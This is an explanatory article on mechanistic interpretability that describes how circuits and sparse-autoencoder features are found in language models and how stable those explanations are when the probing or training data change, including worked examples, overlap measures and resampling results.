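# Instability of mechanistic explanations under changes to the training or probing data

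## How circuits and features are found, and where data come in

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the parts inside the network that produce it. Most of these explanations are circuits or features. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a concept, such as legal language. Researchers compute both from data, and the results often change when the data do, sometimes even when the change should not matter. For example, a new sample of the same kind of prompt can yield a different circuit for the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that there are now proposals to use such explanations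 in safety audits and for regulatory compliance, where an unstable explanation could give people unjustified confidence in a model.

### Patching a single activation

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. The output of one component can therefore reach any later one directly, and each such link counts as an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs but 32,491 edges.

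The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

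Activation patching is the usual way to find out which components are responsible. It needs a second prompt, the contrast input, which resembles the first but lacks the cue for the behaviour. The cue here is that "John" occurs twice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, remove it by changing the second "John" to a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

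1. a clean run on the original prompt;
2. a run on the contrast input, which stores every internal activation;
3. a patched run on the original prompt, in which the experimenter overwrites one activation, for instance what a single head sends along a single edge, with its stored value from the contrast input, while the model computes everything downstream as usual.

The effect score of the edge *e* is the difference in output between the patched run and the clean run:

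*S*(*e*) = *M*(patched run) − *M*(clean run)

where *M* is the logit difference or some other measure of the behaviour. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.6 in the patched run, the edge scores −0.9. Edges that help the model towards the right answer thus score below zero, and edges that work against it score above zero. Both sorts exist. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the score of the correct name. For this reason it is common to rank edges by the size of their effect and ignore the sign.

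Patching can also be done in the opposite direction, by inserting a clean activation into a run on the contrast input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the version above noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, while denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. If the behaviour requires both of two components, noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. Wang and colleagues found this second kind of redundancy when they disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads supplied the name instead.

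The choice of contrast input matters as much as the choice of prompt, since patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of contrasting "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts locates components that deal with the particular politician, but misses any that represent "the answer is a country", because that holds for both prompts. In the Mary and John case, patching with the "Sally" version finds where the model tracks the repetition of a name, whereas a version with two new names in the same grammatical pattern would show where it represents the names themselves. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the contrast input "defines the task to a large extent". Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching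 result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

### From effect scores to a circuit

One prompt pair yields one score per edge, but a circuit is meant to explain a behaviour in general. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, most methods therefore score every edge on every prompt in a dataset, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the largest averages. Hanna and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 sentences for indirect object identification and looked for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the model's edges. They preferred a greedy search, which builds up the circuit step by step, to simply taking the top-scoring edges. Methods vary in how they select edges, but they differ mainly in how they score them.

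Exact patching repeats the experiment above for every edge. This requires a separate model run for each edge on each prompt, or more than 32 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which combines the three steps in a single pass. It starts with the whole model and works back from the output towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the contrast activation and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from those of the intact model, averaged over the dataset. The distance used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. If substituting the activation increases this distance by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Each test therefore runs on a model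 that already lacks the edges removed so far, so the order of removal can affect the result, as it did in one of the paper's experiments. On the greater-than task described below, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the output as if it changed in a straight line when an edge's activation changes:

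estimated *S*(*e*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · ∇*M*

Here *z* is the activation on the original prompt, *z*′ is the activation on the contrast input, and ∇*M* is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to a very small change at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model estimate the scores for all edges at once, but the estimates can be inaccurate. On one task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and exact scores (R² = 0.27). The method fails where the gradient is near zero at the original prompt, because an edge then scores near zero however much a full swap would change the output.

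EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is the repair that Hanna and colleagues proposed. It keeps the formula but replaces the single gradient with an average of the gradients at several points on the way from the contrast input to the original prompt:

estimated *S*(*e*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇*M*ₖ

The *k*-th gradient is computed at a numerical blend of the two prompts, and *m* = 5 blends are enough in practice. On six tasks, the correlation between EAP-IG scores and exact scores stayed above 0.8 and was always higher than EAP's. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, EAP-IG gave the best circuits on average. Exact patching did not always beat it, perhaps because exact patching takes more compute and was therefore run on fewer prompts. Exact patching and its approximations also share a deeper limitation. They score each edge alone, but the effect of removing many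 edges together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

### Two more tasks, and faithfulness

Two other tasks recur in this literature. The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. The contrast input changes the start year to 1701. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the contrast input replaces "keys" with "key". Studies of greater-than usually measure the total probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid ones. For agreement, some studies use this measure and others use the logit difference.

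A list of top-scoring edges is not yet an explanation, because nothing so far guarantees that those edges suffice for the behaviour. Faithfulness is the standard check. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompts but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the contrast input, so that only the circuit carries the cue. In the version of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, the score is

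faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

where *m* is the circuit's performance in this test, *b* the whole model's performance on the original prompts and *b*′ its performance on the contrast inputs. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model without the cue. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the contrast inputs give 0 and the circuit gives 2.8, then faithfulness is 0.8. Scores can exceed 1, since a circuit may omit edges that hold the model back.

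The hand-built circuits did well by this kind of test. The indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference, and the greater-than circuit had a probability difference of 72.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for the full model. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names, rather than with values from a matched contrast input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the test procedures in several well-known circuit studies and found that no two were identical. Faithfulness is also an average over prompts, so it too depends on the data.

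### A toy circuit

A model with three edges shows how data can determine which edges end up in a circuit. Suppose the rule is to keep two of the three edges, and the sizes of their effects on three prompts are as follows.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average of all three | Average without prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
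| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The circuit consists of A and B when all three prompts are used, but of A and C when the third is removed, even though the model and the individual scores stay the same. B is included only because of the third prompt. Its average score over all three prompts is only about 0.03 higher than C's, but the cut-off includes B and excludes C. The choice of average also matters. The median score is 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so a researcher who used medians would have chosen A and C from the full set of prompts.

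We cannot tell from these numbers which circuit is better. Prompt 3 may be a fluke, in which case B is in the circuit only because the sample happened to include that prompt. Or it may represent a class of prompts on which the model depends on B, in which case the circuit without B is misleading.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

Circuits of heads and MLPs locate a behaviour without saying what the activations mean. Single neurons are a poor guide to meaning, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to store them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes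 one of the language model's activation vectors *x* and does two things:

*c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

The first line, the encoder, computes a list of coefficients, and the ReLU function sets any negative one to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions *f* from a learned dictionary. Each of these directions is a feature, and its coefficient shows how strongly the feature is present in the text at that point. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the dictionary to make this loss small:

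loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*ₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. α sets the balance between the two. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same two-part objective, but with separate weights for the encoder and the decoder, where Cunningham and colleagues used one set for both. Other designs change the sparsity term. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that because the penalty in the formula grows with the size of a coefficient, it makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active its features are. One popular alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

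Neither term in the loss depends on what a feature means, so features are labelled after training, often by another language model. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of text on which a feature was active and had it write a description. They then had a model predict the feature's activity on other text from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description at all. A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, and it can change even when the feature's direction does not.

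### Three places where data enter

The word "data" covers three different things in this work.

The language model's training data are the texts used to set its weights. The Pythia models, a family of open models that interpretability researchers often use, were trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile.

An SAE's training data are the texts that researchers run through a finished language model to collect activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) ran web text from the FineWeb collection through models including Gemma-2-2B and trained SAEs on up to 500 million of the resulting activations. They held the language models' weights fixed throughout. Using different text can change the SAE's dictionary without changing the language model.

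The probing data are the inputs used to search for an explanation: the Mary and John prompts, their contrast inputs, and the passages from which GPT-4 writes a feature's description. Papers on circuits usually call these prompts "the dataset", which readers can mistake for training data. Conmy and colleagues note that they do not train models on theirs.

The same collection of text can serve more than one of these purposes. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and Cunningham and colleagues later used it to train SAEs on Pythia's activations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, built copying prompts from rare and from common tokens, and searched for a circuit on each set. Their experiment varied the probing data and kept each Pythia model's weights fixed.

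Only a change to the model's training data changes the model itself. Retraining produces different weights, and a new circuit may correctly describe the new model. Other changes to the data leave the weights fixed, but an explanation that changes with them is not necessarily wrong. The same model can process two sets of prompts through different internal mechanisms, and correct explanations of the two sets would then differ.

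## What it means for an explanation to be stable

An explanation is stable if it changes little when its data change in a way that should not matter. To put a number on this, a researcher has to decide which changes to make and how to measure the difference between two explanations. Stability is then an average:

stability = mean of sim(*A*(*D*₁), *A*(*D*₂))

*A* is the method that finds the explanation, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are two versions of the data that differ by one of the chosen changes, and sim is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical explanations. For instance, Méloux and colleagues draw 100 datasets from one source, find a circuit on each, and average the similarity over all 4,950 pairs. Stability is therefore a property of a method applied to a kind of data. If a circuit has been computed only once, its stability is unknown, and a method can be stable under one kind of change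 but not another.

### Which changes should matter least

A new draw from the same source, such as another 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts from the same generator, should matter least. Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts the source could produce, and a dataset only approximates that average. A new draw does not change the true average, so any difference between the two circuits is sampling error. Researchers who have only one dataset imitate new draws with the bootstrap. A bootstrap dataset is as large as the original but leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts and repeats others.

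Deleting a few examples at random changes the data less than drawing a new sample, because nearly all the original examples remain. But a deliberate deletion can remove every instance of a rare kind of prompt, so that the remaining prompts represent a slightly different task.

Rewording an input preserves its meaning for a human reader but gives the model different tokens. Expecting the same circuit assumes that the model processes paraphrases alike, which may be false. There is the least reason to expect the same circuit when the domain changes, for example from everyday sentences to legal contracts, so finding it there would be an interesting discovery about the model.

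### Stability without faithfulness, and other combinations

A method that ignores its data and always returns the first 200 edges in the model's parameter file would be perfectly stable under every change to the data, even though the circuit it returns explains nothing about the model.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to fix unstable features, keep each dictionary direction close to a blend of typical activations. Separate training runs ended with similar dictionaries, but they had also started from identical ones, so the comparison could not show whether runs with different starts would converge. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested this on Pythia-160M by giving two runs different random starts. The distance between their dictionaries (zero if identical) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while two ordinary TopK SAEs with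 random starts reached 0.17. Brzozowski and Chung reserve the word "stabilization" for convergence from different starting points, because they argue that only such convergence shows that the data are shaping the result. They tested one layer of one language model, so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere.

The reverse case, a faithful but unstable explanation, is just as easy to construct. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Sampling noise may determine which head enters the circuit, and both resulting circuits can reproduce the model's behaviour.

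Identifiability concerns what unlimited evidence would settle. If one edge is slightly more important than another, enough prompts will reveal it but ten may not, so the answer is identifiable even though the estimate is unstable. If two heads are exactly equivalent, no amount of data can single one out, yet a method that always breaks ties in favour of the earlier head would be stable. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat high instability as consistent with non-identifiability but not as proof of it, although there are proofs that several circuits can fit a behaviour equally well.

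A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues separates these issues for SAEs. It gives four conditions under which an SAE trained on a random part of the activations comes to have the same features as one trained on all of them, as the amount of data grows:

1. both runs have the same objective;
2. the average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over all possible activations;
3. training finds the best dictionary for its sample;
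4. only one dictionary is best overall, apart from the order of its features.

More data help to satisfy the second condition but can do nothing for the fourth.

An explanation generalises if it still works on new data. In a transfer test, researchers keep the circuit fixed and measure its faithfulness on different prompts. They may find the same circuit in every new sample from one template, yet that circuit can still fail on sentences with another structure. Two datasets can also yield different circuits that each work well on the prompts used to find the other.

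### The arithmetic of overlap

For circuits, the usual similarity score is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in either. The toy circuits, A and B in one case and A and C in the other, share one edge out of three, so their index is 1/3. Yet each circuit has half of its edges in common with the other. The index is always lower than this more intuitive share, except at 0 and 1. For two circuits of equal size,

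share of edges in common = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

An index of 0.56 means that the circuits share about 72 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing about 89 percent.

Two circuits of different sizes cannot score 1 on the Jaccard index, even when the larger contains every edge of the smaller. For example, a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit scores 0.001. When the method also determines how many edges to keep, a low score may therefore reflect a difference in size more than a difference in which edges are important.

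Very small circuits cause another difficulty, because the index can take only a few values. Two circuits of three edges each can score 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 and nothing in between. If two circuits of *k* edges differ in a single edge, their index is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1):

| Edges in each circuit | Index if one edge differs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.99 |

Two equal-sized circuits with fewer than nine edges each must therefore be identical to reach 0.8. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues obtained circuits of 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings. One circuit of 3 edges had an index of 0.286 with their reference circuit of 6. This low score overstates their disagreement, because two of the three edges were in the reference circuit and the highest possible score for circuits of these sizes was 0.5.

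The index also gives every edge the same weight. The toy circuits share A, by far the most important edge, and differ only in B and C, which are nearly tied. Weighting each edge by its average effect on all three prompts raises the overlap from 0.33 to 0.51. Equal weights can also overstate stability, since a 200-edge circuit could lose its most important edge and still score 0.99 against the original. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their unweighted scores might hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

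### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random circuits will share some edges. If each has *k* of the model's *E* edges, they share *k*²/*E* on average. Dividing this by the number of edges in either circuit, 2*k* − *k*²/*E*, gives an approximate index for chance overlap:

*J* by chance ≈ *k* / (2*E* − *k*)

Two random circuits of 200 edges each, drawn from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, would share between one and two edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.003. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared 7,561 circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, found with different but defensible settings and samples of prompts. The mean index was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for a circuit of median size, but half of all pairs scored 0.04 or less. Mahale concludes that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much".

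Chance matters far more when a circuit takes up a large part of the model. Statisticians met this problem earlier, when they studied how reliably an algorithm selects the same variables for a predictive model. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) includes correction for chance in a list of properties that a stability measure should have, and *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) faults an extension of the Jaccard index for lacking it. One corrected measure is the consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports alongside the Jaccard index. For two sets of *k* items out of *E* that have *r* in common, it is

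consistency = (*rE* − *k*²) / (*k*(*E* − *k*))

The chance-corrected overlap score equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. The two toy circuits score −0.5 because they share only one edge, which is less than expected by chance. Two random selections of two edges from the same three always share at least one edge, and share 1.33 on average.

### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Even a corrected score compares circuits only with random sets. A harder test is whether two circuits for the same task resemble each other more than circuits for different tasks do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They built circuits from units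 rather than edges, once using whole components (heads and MLPs) and once using individual neurons inside the MLPs. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the prompts.

Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if it matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded how much accuracy the model lost on 200 fresh prompts.

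| Measure | Whole components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units in the model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard index between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 on average | near 0 for most pairs |

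The component circuits look very reliable, but they are not specific to a task. Disabling the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as disabling the science-question circuit does. In Gemma 2, Boolean logic and indirect object identification had identical circuits. The neuron circuits are specific to a task, but few neurons recur across its prompts. Features from ready-made SAEs for Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave broadly the same results.

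Part of the overlap comes from the kind of component that EAP-IG favours. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs, and its circuits contain about 23 units, most of them MLPs. Two random sets of 23 MLPs out of 26 would have about 79 percent of their combined units in common. The circuits for different tasks in the two Gemma models averaged 83 and 88 percent, which is not much higher. If all 234 components count as candidates, the chance level is only 5 percent, and the same overlap looks impressive. A correction for chance therefore depends on which components are counted as candidates for the circuit.

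The discovery method also affected the circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching, another gradient-based method. For the same task, the component circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG had an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

The component circuits may still be correct. Disabling them usually did more damage than disabling random components of the same types, although Boolean logic was an exception. Models may rely on the same general components for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the beginning-of-text marker. A circuit made of such components could be stable and faithful but still reveal little about how the model does addition in particular. A study that reports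 high overlap between samples of one task should therefore also report the overlap between tasks, for the same model and method.

The low figure for neurons also needs careful interpretation, because it describes variation between single prompts, whereas stability as defined above compares whole datasets. Averages over 1,000 prompts can agree closely even if individual prompts differ a great deal.

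### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The Jaccard index does not work directly for SAE features, because two training runs almost never learn exactly the same direction and list their features in arbitrary order. A researcher first has to decide which features correspond. The standard measure is the cosine similarity of two directions *f* and *g*:

cos(*f*, *g*) = (*f* · *g*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*g*‖)

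The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual cutoff for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since two random directions in the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But it is a loose standard for calling two features the same.

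The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which allows several features to claim the same partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that the cosines are as follows:

| | Feature Y₁ | Feature Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature X₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature X₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

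Both X₁ and X₂ have Y₁ as their nearest neighbour, so the simple rule counts two matches above 0.7. Hungarian matching pairs X₁ with Y₂ and X₂ with Y₁, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, and only the second pair, at 0.8, passes the cutoff.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, set a stricter rule that later studies adopted. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They varied the random starting weights and kept the data fixed, but the rule works equally well for dictionaries trained on different data. They chose the cutoff after seeing that similarities fell into a high group and a low group.

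The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched features either way, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found 98 percent overlap between the features matched by the two rules. The cutoff matters more. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the proportion of stable features fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. It is therefore safer to compare SAE types at the same cutoff than to rely on any single percentage.

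In an extreme example of how much the criterion matters, Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 66.6 percent of features, but only 2.2 percent also passed the 0.7 cutoff. Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two features match. In another of their SAEs, one such pair had a feature labeled as medical topics and a feature labeled as mathematical expressions and code. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average best cosine, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that are shared under the strict rule.

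Cosines can also be high simply because all of a model's activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Dictionary directions that stay close to the activations will then resemble one another whatever they represent. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres. The average fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

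Two features with a high decoder cosine add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but they may be active on different texts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends counting both the pairs with a high cosine and the pairs for which removing either feature has a similar effect on the model's output.

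## Drawing a new sample of prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same source. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, and so distinguish what it is meant to capture from what a researcher can compute.

### Target, estimate and selection

The target is the mean effect of an edge over every pair of prompts that the task could produce:

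μ(*e*) = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′)]

Here *x* is an original prompt, *x*′ is its contrast input, *S* is the edge's exact patching score on that pair, and E stands for the average over all possible pairs. Nobody can run the model on all of them, so the researcher averages over the *n* pairs in a dataset:

*Ŝ*(*e*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *S*(*e*, *x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢ)

A selection rule then turns the list of averages into a circuit. Chance enters when the researcher draws the *n* pairs. How far a sample average typically lies from the target depends on the number of pairs and on σ(*e*), the standard deviation of the edge's score from one prompt to the next:

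standard error of *Ŝ*(*e*) = σ(*e*) / √*n*

Méloux and colleagues measured σ by computing exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. Patching the same edge on the same pair always gives the same result, so exact scores have no measurement error, and this spread reflects real differences in how much an edge matters to different prompts. When they used EAP estimates instead, the approximation added more spread, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because exact patching takes a lot of compute, they made this comparison on only one task and one small model. They also used plain EAP, whereas the circuits described below come from EAP-IG, which approximates exact scores more closely.

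A standard deviation of half the mean is not alarming in itself, because the average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of only 1.6 percent of its value. A standard deviation as large as the mean would raise this to 3.2 percent. Adding prompts does not remove systematic error, however, because the average EAP score approaches the mean of the EAP estimates, which can differ from the mean of the exact effects. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP shifted the scores as well as spreading them out.

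### How a cutoff magnifies noise

Small errors in the averages matter when the selection rule has to choose between edges of similar importance. Suppose that two edges have true mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09, that the score of each has a standard deviation of 0.10 from prompt to prompt, and that the two scores vary independently. The circuit has room for only one of them. The difference between their sample averages is 0.01 in expectation, with a standard error of

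√2 × 0.10 / √*n*

For 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.014, which is larger than the difference itself, and the weaker edge ranks above the stronger one in 24 percent of samples. For 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0045 and the order reverses in only 1.3 percent of samples.

Studies of stability compare pairs of circuits, and two samples disagree if the order of the edges is reversed in only one of them. The chance of this is 36 percent with 100 prompts and 2.5 percent with 1,000. The gap between the edges' means matters even more than the number of prompts. If the true means were 0.100 and 0.099, the order would still reverse in 41 percent of samples of 1,000, and the researcher would need 100 times as many prompts to match the earlier error rates.

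Both edges are scored on the same prompts, so real scores are not independent. If a prompt that raises one score tends to raise the other, part of the noise cancels in the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the reversal rate for 100 prompts falls from 24 to 16 percent. A negative correlation would increase the rate.

How much resampling changes a circuit depends on how many edges lie near the cutoff. If the weakest edge included is much stronger than the strongest edge excluded, resampling will rarely change the circuit. If dozens of edges near the cutoff are nearly tied, each new sample yields a different subset of them, even though every average is accurate to within a few percent.

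Pruning can turn one reversal near the cutoff into the loss of a whole branch of the circuit. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues repeatedly remove any component that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, until no such components remain. If the only selected edge that carries a head's output falls below the cutoff, the edges leading into that head are removed too.

### One hundred resamples

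Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from each original dataset and repeated the whole search on each of the 100. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They recorded the overlap between circuits and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

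Bootstrap circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561 and a mean circuit error of 0.440. For new datasets the figures were 0.790 and 0.300, and for paraphrases 0.799 and 0.150. These averages cover very different cases:

| Task and model | Edges in original circuit | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new data | Error, original data | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
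| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
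| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small has a perfect score, but it has only one edge, which just has to remain the strongest in every sample. Without this case, the bootstrap average is 0.50. The seven-edge circuits for indirect object identification in Llama varied much more, with a mean index of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Some pairs of samples must have produced nearly the same circuit and others almost completely different ones.

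Méloux and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models. The circuit for the agreement task in GPT-2 small has only one edge, and the reported averages omit GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, so indirect object identification is the only real comparison. On that task, the circuits in GPT-2 small were nearly three times as large as those in the Llama models, so model size and circuit size changed together.

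Many of these circuits also explain the model poorly. An error of 0.80 means that the circuit and the model disagree on four prompts out of five. The original circuits in the table have at most 26 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 325 to 650. Disagreement among tiny, unfaithful circuits is weak evidence about whether larger and more faithful ones would also vary. The most informative row is therefore indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the circuits match the model on 89 percent of prompts but have an index of only 0.67. For two circuits of 20 edges, this means that each has 4 edges that the other lacks.

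The overlaps for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. Méloux and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that several incompatible circuits fit the data equally well. Pruning could also explain them, since circuits would split into groups if pruning keeps or removes a whole branch at once. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the bootstrap looks worse than new data

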